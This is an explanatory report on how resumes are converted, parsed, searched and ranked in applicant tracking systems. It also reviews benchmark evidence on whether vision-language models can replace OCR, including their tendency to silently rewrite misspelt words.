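# Replacing OCR and Resume Parsing with AI, and the Evidence on Automated Applicant Screening

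## How a resume is read, stored, searched and ranked

Resume screening is the stage of hiring at which an employer decides which applicants to consider further. Employers with many applicants screen them in an applicant tracking system, a database with workflow software that holds each application from arrival to offer or rejection. A resume parser fills that database by sorting the text of each resume into fields such as name, employer, job title and dates. If a resume arrives as an image, optical character recognition (OCR) first has to convert it to text. Newer AI models can read a page, extract the facts and score the applicant, so they may replace some of these older tools. But a model's accuracy in reading resumes is little evidence that it judges applicants correctly.

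This section follows one example resume, a two-column PDF from an invented payroll manager named Zoë Brandt. The narrow left column lists her phone number, city and skills. The wide right column lists her jobs, the latest at Harlow Foods from March 2021 to the present.

### From file to plain text

The system first has to be able to read the file. Lever's *Understanding resume parsing*, a help page from a maker of applicant tracking systems, lists Word, PDF, RTF and HTML among the formats its parser can read, and rules out image files such as JPG and PNG. Greenhouse's *Why didn't the candidate's resume import correctly?*, from a rival firm, adds that unrecognised characters or too little information can also cause failures. If Brandt had photographed a printout and uploaded the JPG to a system like Lever's, the file would be attached to her profile, but the profile's fields would be empty.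 A search of those fields would miss her unless someone typed in her details.

A PDF exported from a word processor normally has a text layer, which stores the characters and their positions on the page. Software can copy this text directly, so the file may not need OCR. Lever suggests checking for a text layer by trying to highlight the words with the cursor. A plain scan or photograph doesn't have one. Traditional OCR, which makes little or no use of a language model, converts the page to black and white and identifies which dark shapes are characters, as IBM's *What is optical character recognition (OCR)?* describes.

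Many pipelines combine the PDF's text layer with OCR. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the Chinese company Alibaba that extracts the text layer first, masks the areas it covers, and runs OCR only on what remains, such as a phone number inside a graphic. *OCRia-nano-1*, a document parser from November 2026, also uses the PDF's own text and runs OCR where that text is missing or unusable.

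Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how many resumes arrive as scans or images, but two vendors give figures for their own documents. Textkernel's *Getting Started*, its parser guide for programmers, reports that about 5% of documents need OCR. Recruitly's *How we picked the best OCR for reading CVs at scale* puts the share at about 25% of some 100,000 resumes a month. Neither company explains how it counted. Recruitly serves recruitment agencies and takes in phone photographs and files sent over WhatsApp, which may explain part of the gap. By either figure, most resumes don't need OCR, so a better OCR engine would not help with them.

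Small OCR errors can make an applicant hard to contact or find. Recruitly compared six OCR engines on two resumes that had broken its software. One engine read the plus sign at the start of every phone number as a 1, which makes the number impossible to dial. Another stripped the umlauts from German names, so a recruiter who searches for the correct spelling may never find the person. Two resumes are far too few to rank the engines, but Recruitly says it has seen both kinds of error in live use.

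The usual measure of such mistakes is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Suppose OCR reads "Payroll Manager Harlow Foods March 2021 to present" correctly except that it turns 2021 into 2027. One word in eight is wrong, so the rate is 12.5%. The rate would be the same if OCR had instead misread "to" as "lo", a harmless error. A resume can therefore have a low word error rate even if its phone number is unusable.

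A PDF with a text layer can still parse badly, because the stored characters may be garbled even if the page looks fine on screen. Textkernel attributes the vast majority of parsing problems to the conversion into plain text, which happens before parsing begins, and most of its bug reports to corrupt PDFs.

Brandt's file has a sound text layer, but its two columns create a problem of reading order, the sequence in which the blocks on a page are meant to follow one another. Simple software goes left to right and top to bottom, straight across both columns. Her resume would come out like this:

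- +44 20 7946 0182 Payroll Manager
- London Harlow Foods
- SQL, CPP March 2021 – present

Even if every word of a multi-column resume is read correctly, a parser could easily take "London Harlow Foods" as the employer and March 2021 as the date of the applicant's CPP, a payroll certificate. The drugmaker Roche warns applicants about this in its *Resume Parsing FAQ* and advises them to avoid columns altogether.

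Zhu and colleagues found non-linear, multi-column layouts in about 20% of resumes. Textkernel's *Improving extraction from Column Resumes* gives two estimates, at least 15% and 10–15%. Textkernel's older software looked for vertical gaps in the text and applied rules to decide which gaps separated columns. The rules were cautious because a wrong split can separate a label such as "Phone" from its number, so they missed many columns.

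Textkernel then trained a model to make the same decision. For gaps that did mark columns, the share of correct decisions rose from 60% to 82%. Annotators judged about 700 resumes without knowing which version had processed them, and the share with well-ordered text rose from 62% to 90%. Textkernel was testing its own product, but it also admitted that the earlier version had often scrambled people's resumes.

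### From plain text to fields

The oldest parsers used rules that programmers wrote as lists of keywords and patterns, such as "four digits, a dash, four digits" for a range of years. Rules can work well for dividing a resume into sections. *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models* (2020) used them to split resumes into six sections, such as education and work experience, and a check of 200 random resumes found that 97% were split correctly. *End-to-End Resume Parsing and Finding Candidates for a Job Description using BERT* (2019) used rules about font size and placement to find headings, and about spacing to separate columns. However, each new layout may need a new rule, which has to work with all the existing ones.

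Statistical parsers learned from labelled examples. *Resume Information Extraction with Cascaded Hybrid Model* (Yu, Guan and Zhou, 2005) describes one that made two passes over a resume. The first pass labelled each paragraph as personal information, education, research experience and so on, using a hidden Markov model, which picks the sequence of labels that best fits both the words in each paragraph and the usual order of sections. The second pass searched only the relevant paragraphs for details. It used another hidden Markov model to find schools and degrees, which tend to come in a set order. Names and phone numbers can appear anywhere, so it found them with a classifier that labelled each piece of text separately.

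Neural networks then replaced the statistical models. They label each word as part of a name, an employer, a date or none of these, without engineers having to specify by hand which clues to use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) reports that the statistical models had reached over 80% accuracy on most fields but needed a lot of that manual work. Later models also used each word's position on the page. One of them, LayoutLM, did about 15% better than text-only methods at reading documents in general. The newest systems use large language models, which can extract fields by following instructions in ordinary language.

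Researchers score all of these with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of what the parser extracted that is right. Recall is the share of what was there that the parser found. Say Brandt's resume contains ten facts, and the parser fills eight fields, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

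F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a parser cannot get a high F1 by filling in only the one field it is most likely to extract correctly.

The two-pass parser shows why both precision and recall are needed. Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,200 Chinese resumes against a version that searched the whole document at once. With two passes, precision for education details rose from 59% to 71%, while recall slipped from 77.4% to 76.8%. For personal details, precision rose from 77% to 87%, but recall fell from 82% to 77%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the first pass can carry over. If it labels the education section as something else, the second pass looks for the degree in the wrong place. To reduce these errors, they also searched the blocks next to the chosen one.

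F1 scores from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers define a correct answer differently. Yu and colleagues accepted an answer that overlapped the right one by more than 90%, while other researchers require an exact match with what a human annotator marked.

The finished fields go into the applicant's profile, next to the original file. The parser also needs the date when the applicant wrote the resume, so that it can calculate the length of a job listed as running to "present". Textkernel says getting this date wrong matters more than a mistake in any other setting. Suppose Brandt last revised her resume in March 2022, when she had been at Harlow Foods for one year. The employer later moves its old files to a new system, the transfer overwrites the file dates, and the parser processes everything again in December 2026. It then calculates that she has worked there for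 nearly six years. In a large batch, this error pushes the oldest applications towards the top because those applicants appear to have the most experience.

### Search, knockout questions and ranking

OCR turns an image into characters, and search returns a list of applicants from whatever the database holds. Employers began using the two together when resumes came on paper. Oklahoma State University's *Scannable Résumés*, a handout for engineering students last revised in 2017, describes the sequence: the employer scans the page, OCR makes a text file, the file goes into a central database, and a recruiter searches it by keyword. The software then ranks the resumes by the percentage of keywords they contain.

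Keyword search still works fairly well when columns are scrambled, because "payroll" remains somewhere in the text. Differences in wording cause more trouble. If the recruiter enters "payroll", "SQL", "SAP" and "Certified Payroll Professional", Brandt matches two of the four terms, and the search misses her certificate because she lists it as "CPP". For this reason, a handout on Santa Clara University's website advises applicants to include both the acronym and the full term. Careers guidance from NIH, the US medical research agency, says some systems judge the strength of a skill by how often the term appears. In such a system, an applicant who repeats "payroll" fifteen times outranks one who mentions it twice. Both sources are advice to job seekers, and neither is based on tests of the systems it describes.

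Searching with embeddings is one way around the wording problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, produced by a model trained to give similar items similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. If "payroll manager" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), "wages supervisor" might be (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and "forklift driver" (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). On cosine similarity, a standard comparison in which 1 means the same direction, "payroll manager" scores 0.99 with "wages supervisor" and 0.27 with "forklift driver". A search for "payroll manager" can therefore find a resume that says "wages supervisor", even though the two titles share no words. It can also return people with similar resumes who lack a licence that the law requires for the job.

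Much automatic rejection is based on the application form rather than the resume, so better OCR or parsing would not change it. Knockout questions on the form are usually yes/no or multiple choice, and a wrong answer ends the application. SAP calls these questions disqualifiers in its recruiting software, and excludes free-text questions because the system could not identify a correct answer. An employer can also set a minimum total score, and the software disqualifies anyone below it. Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* describes similar rules, with a setting for how many business days to wait before sending the rejection email.

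Software can also rank applicants by their answers on the application form. Oracle's *Question and Competency Properties* gives the example of a question about office software, where Word and Excel are required and three other programs are "assets" worth 1, 3 and 2 points. An applicant who has Word, Excel and the programs worth 1 and 3 points gets four out of six, or 67%. The score simply adds up what applicants claim about themselves, using weights the recruiter thought reasonable when setting up the job.

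A person usually reviews the results last. In Oracle's system, the recruiter sees the scored list and can loosen or tighten the criteria if the list looks too short or too long, according to *Understanding the Prescreening Section in the Requisition*. In US federal hiring, some agencies run an automated review and then have a specialist check the application by hand, according to USAJOBS's *Resumes are scanned for keywords by an automated system*.

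Human review is more likely to catch an applicant who was wrongly passed than one who was wrongly rejected. State of Tennessee's *Why did I get an email saying I met the qualifications* describes one such process. If an applicant answers "Yes" to the question about minimum qualifications, a recruiter reviews the application and sends a second email if the claim can't be verified. An applicant who answers "No" is rejected automatically, so no recruiter sees the application even if the answer was an accident. A recruiter who stops reading before the end of a long list will also miss an applicant whom a parsing error has placed at the bottom. Surveys and audits are needed to show how often employers let the software's decision stand.

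### Three meanings of "replacing OCR with AI search"

The phrase can describe three quite different changes.

**A vision-language model reads the page and fills the fields.** It takes images as well as text, so it can turn a picture of Brandt's resume directly into a structured record. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) applies small models of this kind to documents. The change removes OCR, reading order and field extraction as separate steps, and leaves storage, search and ranking as they were. It also removes the plain text in between. Textkernel tells customers who find a mistake to check the converted text first, to see whether conversion or parsing caused it. With a single model, there may be no such text to check. Recruitly keeps transcription and extraction separate, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to transcribe the pages that need OCR and a separate language model to extract the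 fields.

**A search index holds page images and no text.** Here a model converts each page image into one or more embeddings and the recruiter's query into another. The software returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so search works without OCR, field extraction or working out the reading order. But the index cannot fill in Brandt's profile on its own. The employer still needs her phone number to call her, and needs text to filter by an exact term or a number of years.

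**A language model judges text that ordinary software extracted.** The model replaces keyword matching or weighted scores, and perhaps the recruiter's first look, but all the reading steps remain. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an experiment on hiring decisions by language models, gave the models plain resume text, a line of skills extracted by conventional pattern and keyword matching, and the occupational category. If an employer did the same with Brandt's file, the model would work from the extracted text, including the scrambled columns. A scanned resume would still need OCR first.

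## Benchmarks of document reading with and without OCR

An employer can drop OCR without losing accuracy only if a vision-language model gets as much from the image of a page as a language model gets from the page's OCR text. Researchers from Stanford University and the software company SAP tested this by giving eleven models the same business documents as OCR text, as page images, and as both together (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, *OCR or Not?*, March 2026).

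### The same documents as text and as images

The test used about 1,000 documents in at least nine languages, divided into a supply-chain set and a finance set. Annotators had marked the correct values by hand. Each model had to return a structured record containing general fields, such as an order number, followed by the quantity, unit and material code of each line item. The OCR text came from SAP's own engine, which uses spaces to preserve the layout. SAP puts the engine's accuracy above 90% and says it beats the major platforms' OCR services in internal tests, so the page images were compared with a strong OCR baseline.

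These are the average F1 scores on the two sets for seven of the models:

| Model | Page image | OCR text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

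Only four of the eleven models, Nova Pro and the three Gemini models, scored higher from images than from OCR text. The choice of model made fairly little difference with OCR text, where scores fell between 66 and 74, but it mattered more with images, where they ranged from 50 to 77. Claude 3 Opus scored 20 points lower from images than from OCR text.

The GPT-4o average for images looks like a misprint. Its scores on the two sets were 75.5 and 68.9, which average 72.2, so dropping OCR would have lowered its average by 0.6 points rather than 2.7. The best result for images, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, depended on the type of document. It scored 87.3 from images and 78.4 from OCR text on supply-chain documents, but 66.4 from images and 69.8 from OCR text on financial documents.

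Shen and colleagues also had language models sort the mistakes by cause. They report the fewest errors with page images and the most with OCR text. That result presumably describes one of the stronger models, because the average F1 across all eleven models was higher with OCR text (about 71, against 68 with images).

Models made different mistakes with images than with OCR text. With images, they confused similar characters. One read the material code "KL-840I" as "KL-8401", and another code came back with a Greek chi in place of the X, which looks the same on screen but would make a search for the code fail. With OCR text, the characters were usually right but their positions were less clear. One model reported a quantity of 12 instead of 3 because it took the number from a neighbouring row. Another mixed up item numbers and quantities because the OCR text ran the two columns together, much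 as simple software would scramble Zoë Brandt's resume.

Some of the errors were harmless. One document had "002" printed as an item number, but the annotators' answer was "2", so the model lost credit for copying what was on the page. A low F1 can therefore partly reflect unclear instructions about format.

Shen and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They described the fields more clearly, tightened the output format and told the model to double-check its work. Its average score from images rose from 76.8 to 78.9. This gain is about as large as the original gap between images and OCR text. But they didn't test the new instructions with OCR text, so the advantage of images may not have grown.

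Estimated costs ranged from $0.001 a page for Gemini 1.5 Pro to $0.05 for Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4o at $0.006. At those rates, processing 10,000 two-page resumes would cost $20 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and $1,000 with Claude 3 Opus. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took about 1.4 seconds a page, and the slowest took 7.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest. The documents also weren't resumes, which are mostly job titles, dates and prose rather than a table of codes and quantities like a delivery note.

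### A comparison with a standard OCR service

SAP's study used a language model in every condition, so it provides little evidence about the older combination of OCR and hand-written rules. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock included that combination in a test on bank checks. They generated 750 synthetic check images and asked each system for the payee, amount, date and bank. The baseline was Microsoft's Azure OCR service, followed by patterns that the team wrote for each field.

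| System | F1 | Checks with all four fields right | Seconds per check | Estimated cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OCR + hand-written patterns | 0.395 | 0% | 8.6 | $1.50 |
| Azure OCR + GPT-4.1 | 0.917 | 40.7% | 18.1 | $3 |
| GPT-4.1 from the image | 0.909 | 45.4% | 12.2 | $4 |
| GPT-5 from the image | 0.928 | 41.7% | 26.3 | $25 |

In the first three rows, replacing the patterns with GPT-4.1 while keeping the same OCR service raised F1 from 0.395 to 0.917. Replacing the OCR as well changed almost nothing, so nearly all the improvement came from how the system interpreted the text.

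The scores for the bank field support this. GPT-4.1 identified the right bank out of three every time from the OCR text, while the patterns scored 0.264. The OCR text must therefore have contained enough information, and the errors came from the patterns. Patel and colleagues meant the patterns as a minimum standard, though, and a commercial resume parser developed over years would presumably do much better. Still, the result suggests that OCR isn't to blame for every failure of an old system.

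Dates were the hardest field for every commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to return anything on the check that looked like a date, so it produced 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions, including examples and an explicit date format, raised its accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%. A resume has many more dates than a check, and a parser has to match each one to the right job.

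The highest scores came from small open models that the team trained on 2,998 other checks. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached an F1 of 0.985 and got all four fields right on 88.9% of checks. However, models trained this way can do much worse on documents from another source. The F1 of a smaller version of the same model fell from 0.983 to 0.593 on Indian-style checks from a different source. Every training check was dated 2024, and the model gave the date of all 400 new checks as "06/05/2024". Resumes don't share a template, so training on a few thousand examples of one design is unlikely to bring an employer similar gains.

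Patel and colleagues estimate that a small self-hosted model becomes cheaper than Azure OCR with GPT-4.1 at about 440,000 documents a month. That is more than four times as many as Recruitly handles.

In a second test, on synthetic insurance application forms with 36 fields, GPT-4.1 again did about equally well from images (76.8% of fields correct) and from OCR text (75.7%). It got only 48% of checkboxes right from images, while its accuracy on ordinary text fields was about 93%.

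### Page-reading scores in late 2026

Most current benchmarks test document parsing, in which a system receives a page image and has to reproduce the whole page, including its text, tables and formulas, in the right order. The system doesn't have to identify which text is the employer and which is the job title.

The most widely used of these benchmarks is OmniDocBench. Version 1.6 has 1,651 PDF pages covering ten types of document, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's description of its own parsing model. The overall score is the average of three parts:

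Overall = (text score + formula score + table score) / 3

The text score comes from edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the text. "Payroll Manager Harlow Foods March 2021 to present" has 50 characters including spaces. If a model reads 2021 as 2027, one character in 50 is wrong, so the edit distance is 0.02 and the text score is 98. The word error rate for the same mistake was 12.5%, which is one reason scores from different benchmarks can look so different.

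The software scores a table by treating it as a tree of rows and cells and counting the changes needed to turn the model's tree into the correct one. It scores a formula by rendering the model's version as an image and checking whether the right characters appear in the right places. A separate edit distance measures reading order but doesn't count toward the overall score.

The best systems now score close to the maximum. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) lists TeleOCR at 96.87, Xiaomi's own model at 96.83 and OvisOCR2 at 96.58. Xiaomi's score is the average of about 96.9 for text, 98.5 for formulas and 95.1 for tables. All three are small, specialized models. The general-purpose models in the same table score lower, including Gemini 3 Pro at 92.91 and GPT-5.2 at 86.59, though Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

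The results look very different on PureDocBench. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced this benchmark, and its September revision covers 58 models. The researchers had language models write 1,475 pages as HTML, the code behind web pages, and took the correct answers from that code. People then screened the pages and checked the answers. Each page comes in three versions:

- a clean image
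- a digitally degraded image, with effects such as blur, uneven lighting or heavy compression
- a "real" image, which might be a phone photograph of a printout, a photograph of a screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media

GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest average score across the three versions, at 79.69, compared with a mean of 63.84. Digital degradation lowers scores by 3.34 points on average, and real images lower them by 11.61. On real images, general-purpose models lose 9.30 points, while specialists that process a page in several stages lose 14.23. TeleOCR leads on clean pages with 87.16 but drops to 69.08 on real ones, where Gemini 3.6 Flash is first with 75.73. The best model for exported PDFs may therefore be a poor choice for photographs sent from a phone.

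Two annotators found 83 real images that were too poor to read, mostly long pages that had lost their fine print when photographed. In a check on 51 of the models, leaving these images out raised the average score on real images by 2.32 points and hardly changed the rankings.

### "Pipeline" does not mean traditional OCR

Both benchmarks' tables divide specialised systems into "pipeline" and "end-to-end". Most of the pipelines contain vision-language models too, so the division does not separate traditional OCR from modern AI. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading pipelines, which scores 96.33 on OmniDocBench v1.6. First, a layout model finds the regions of the page, such as paragraphs and tables. A vision-language model with 0.9 billion parameters then reads each region, and ordinary software puts the results together. In an end-to-end system such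 as OvisOCR2, one model reads the whole page in a single pass.

If a pipeline's layout model cuts off the edge of a table or puts two columns in the wrong order, the reading model can't fully correct the error. An end-to-end model processes the whole page throughout. The two approaches now score almost the same on OmniDocBench, where TeleOCR, a pipeline, is 0.29 points ahead of OvisOCR2, an end-to-end model.

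OpenOCR, a small open-source toolkit from 2024, appears to be the closest thing to traditional OCR on PureDocBench. It ranks last with an average of 29.49, mainly because it scores zero on tables. On text alone it scores 58.3, ahead of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 at 51.5 and MiniMax-M3, a general-purpose model, at 44.5. The overall ranking could therefore be badly misleading for pages without tables or formulas.

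### Why one benchmark gives 97 and the other 80

Photographs explain only part of the difference, because the scores are already lower on PureDocBench's clean pages. OvisOCR2 falls from 96.58 on OmniDocBench to 81.53 on those pages, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 falls from 96.33 to 64.46. The best systems also do well on photographed versions of OmniDocBench pages. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* reports that its model scored 95.24 on one such set and 87.94 on a harsher one.

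Scoring may account for some of the rest. PureDocBench averages the same three parts as OmniDocBench, but version 1.6 of OmniDocBench also changed how the software matches a model's output to the correct answer. Even under the same scoring rules, results can vary widely with the pages tested. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* gives the Alibaba team's model a score of 85.54 under the version 1.6 rules on more than 1,000 of the team's own pages, including forms, stamped scans and handwritten notes. That is 11 points lower than its score on OmniDocBench, and it scored only 72.28 on the handwritten pages.

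The mix of documents is probably a major cause. On PureDocBench, average scores range from 82.9 for academic pages to 42.0 for certificates. In *ParseBench*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) calculated that an earlier version of OmniDocBench was 62% Chinese and that only 6% came from businesses, all of it financial reports. They built their own benchmark from about 2,000 pages of insurance, financial and government documents. One part tests whether a system leaves out text, invents text or puts it in the wrong order, and the best systems scored about 90% on it. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that sells parsing software, and its product came first overall.

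Models may also be overfitted to OmniDocBench, which has been public since 2024 and on which companies compete for first place. PureDocBench uses new pages partly to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap comes from overfitting. PureDocBench also reports mistakes in the answer key of OmniDocBench version 1.5, such as missing and extra words, so a lead of 0.04 points is probably not meaningful.

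I would not treat either number as the accuracy to expect on resumes.

 PureDocBench may be too pessimistic, since its pages are dense machine-written designs, and OmniDocBench may be too optimistic for the reasons above.

### What the scores leave out for resumes

Most resumes arrive with a text layer, so for Brandt's file an employer would need to know whether a model does better from a page image than from the characters already stored in the PDF. None of these three benchmarks tested that. Shen and colleagues compared images with OCR text, Patel and colleagues started from check images, and PureDocBench supplies only images.

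Formulas and tables also make up two-thirds of the overall scores, although they matter little on a resume and few resumes contain a formula. Reading order isn't counted, even though an error in it can put Brandt's skills in the middle of her job history. GLM-5.3-Flash has the best overall score on PureDocBench but scores only 60.4 for reading order, against 75.1 for TeleOCR.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports some model errors that would be serious on a resume. One model left out the whole left sidebar of a laboratory document but kept the main text. The same error on Brandt's resume would remove her phone number, city and skills. Another model gave the skill "Prototyping" the score of 90 that belonged to the skill next to it. Models also changed clearly printed numbers without warning.

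A model can have a high average score and still make at least one error in many documents. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.928 on checks, yet it got all four fields right on fewer than half of them. A resume has far more fields. If a parser got each of 30 fields right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 55% of resumes would have no errors.

Copying a page correctly is easier than extracting specific fields from it. Xiaomi's model scores 96.83 on OmniDocBench, which tests copying, but only 59.09% on the company's own test of field extraction, where an answer had to match exactly after minor clean-up. The two tests use different documents, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the added difficulty of extraction. But a resume parser has to extract fields, and a high score for copying doesn't guarantee that it can.

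## Experiments on how OCR and vision-language models misread text

Traditional OCR often confuses characters that look alike, and the result is usually not a real word. A vision-language model can make the same mistake, but it can also replace a printed word with a more plausible one with no sign of the change, which is called silent rewriting.

Suppose another invented applicant, Mira Carpentier, sends in a scanned resume. She worked for a small firm called Quantim Foods. The two kinds of error might look like this:

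| On the page | Garbled | Silently rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Carpentier | Carpent1er | Carpenter |
| Quantim Foods | Quant1m Foods | Quantum Foods |
| m.carpentier@example.com | rn.carpentier@example.com | m.carpenter@example.com |

Both columns have the same word error rate, but a recruiter would probably notice "Carpent1er" and check the original, while "Mira Carpenter, Quantum Foods" looks correct. The error in the email address is hard to notice in either column because both wrong versions look valid.

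### The FaithC4 experiment

Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon measured silent rewriting with a benchmark called FaithC4 (*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, 2026). They took text from websites, altered some of the words, and turned each text into a clean one-page PDF, so they knew exactly what a faithful transcription would contain. The benchmark has 500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean pages. The English pages have about 600 words each.

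Each page has an unaltered version and up to three altered ones, in which about 5% of the characters differ:

- scrambled, with the inner letters of a word shuffled ("standard" becomes "sdanartd")
- look-alike, with letters swapped for similar ones ("stsndord")
- random, with every letter replaced ("xkpmewqi")

Chinese has no scrambled version because it doesn't put spaces between words.

Fifteen systems transcribed the pages: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five that specialise in documents, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models were prompted for all the text, with no mention of misspellings.

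On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of traditional OCR by less than 0.8 percentage points. The increase was 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised models and up to 6.9 for the general-purpose ones. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the latter, with an increase of at most 0.23 points. These are the English results for scrambled words from nine of the systems:

| System | Type | Word error rate, unaltered pages | Increase with scrambling (points) | Restored words as share of errors on scrambled words | Share of all scrambled words restored |
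|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional | 0.31% | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | traditional | 0.55% | 0.12 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.34% | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 0.16% | 0.61 | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general | 0.40% | 1.94 | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | specialised | 3.04% | 2.47 | 13.52% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.30% | 3.31 | 31.33% | 1.2% |
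| olmOCR-2-7B | specialised | 0.25% | 3.42 | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general | 1.38% | 6.90 | 46.37% | 4.8% |

The second-to-last column gives restored words as a share of each system's errors, and the last column gives them as a share of all scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, and restored words made up 58.63% of those errors, or about 2.8% of all scrambled words. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the 58.63% as a share of all altered words, but that can't be right, because it is far higher than the model's total error rate. Even InternVL3.5-4B, the worst of the systems, restored only about one scrambled word in 20.

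A model can also have a high error rate even if scrambling raises it only slightly. Scrambling raised DeepSeek-OCR-2's error rate less than olmOCR-2-7B's, but DeepSeek-OCR-2 still had the higher final rate (5.5% against 3.7%) because it made more mistakes on normal pages. In the most extreme case, scrambling added only 0.16 points to Tesseract's error rate in Korean, where it already got 40% of the words wrong.

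Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR was the most robust in all three languages, followed by specialised and then general-purpose models. Their Chinese results don't really fit this ranking. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, did slightly better on altered pages than on normal ones, while Tesseract, a traditional OCR engine, did slightly worse.

The scores also leave out pages that a system failed to process, for example because it refused or repeated the same words endlessly. Failures were rare in English, though PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 failed on 2.4% of attempts. It failed on 14.3% in Korean, and Gemma4-E2B failed on 29.6% in Chinese. An employer would at least notice most of these failures. Gemini 3 Flash has no recorded failures in English, but its score covers only 456 of the 500 pages, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why the other 44 are missing.

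### Errors on unaltered words

Most of the additional errors were on unaltered words. On a normal English page, Qwen3-VL-4B got about two words wrong. On a scrambled page, it got about two of the 44 scrambled words wrong, plus 16 of the other 555. The error rate on unaltered words was 7.3 times as high as on normal pages for Qwen3-VL-4B, nine times as high for olmOCR-2-7B, and 1.4 times as high for Tesseract.

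Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and silent rewriting have a common cause, since models that rewrote more words also tended to make more mistakes elsewhere. However, their error count includes missing words, so one skipped line would add many errors. The result suggests that a few strange strings in a resume could make a model less reliable on the ordinary text around them, but a FaithC4 page has dozens of misspelt words, far more than most resumes.

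### Why models rewrite words

A vision-language model produces text one piece at a time, and it has learned which pieces usually follow each other. It can therefore write "problem" even when the image shows "prbolem".

To see when this happens, Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B's internal activity for altered and original versions of the same word. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read only that word. The activity for the two versions was almost identical in the early layers and diverged later, most of all for random letters. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of look-alike ones, but no random ones.

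When the model restored an original word, its internal activity for the altered word had nearly always stayed close to its activity for the original. The model apparently didn't overlook the altered words, since it gave them more weight than the originals in several layers. Lee and colleagues propose that a model rewrites a word when its internal representation remains close enough to that of a familiar word.

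This is plausible, but the main evidence is 20 restored words in one small model. The clearest differences also appeared in the last layer, just before the model answered. A model about to output "problem" would probably look similar inside whether the page had "problem" or "prbolem", so the similarity could be a result of the rewriting rather than its cause.

Vision-language models corrected long misspelt words less often than short ones in one experiment and more often in another. In FaithC4, Qwen3-VL-4B corrected up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 generated images of misspelt signs and labels, such as "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. The models corrected 14% of words with four or five letters and 45% of those with at least ten.

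The difference may come from how much of each word changed. Scrambling moves more letters in a long word, while most of the sign misspellings were small, so long words stayed easy to recognise. If so, names that differ by one letter from a common name or word are the most likely to be misread, and "Carpentier" would be misread more often than a surname that doesn't resemble a familiar name or word.

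The models rewrote words far more often on the signs than in FaithC4. On clear images, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 9% of the misspelt words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 12%, GPT-5.5 19%, and the worst model 59%. Cheng and colleagues designed the scenes to mislead, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary documents. When they greyed out everything except the sign's text, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 12% to under 3%, so the surrounding picture had influenced how it read clear letters.

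Blurring the text had the opposite effect and raised GPT-5.5's rate from 19% to 40%. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) similarly reports that models reading documents depended more on the surrounding language as image resolution fell. For the same reason, phone photographs of resumes are probably riskier than clean scans.

Traditional OCR depends less on familiar words than vision-language models do, but rare words still reduce its accuracy. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, replaced the words on English pages with strings of random letters. Precision fell from 94% to 90% for the traditional system PaddleOCR-v5, from 99% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 88% to 20% for one compressed setting of DeepSeek-OCR.

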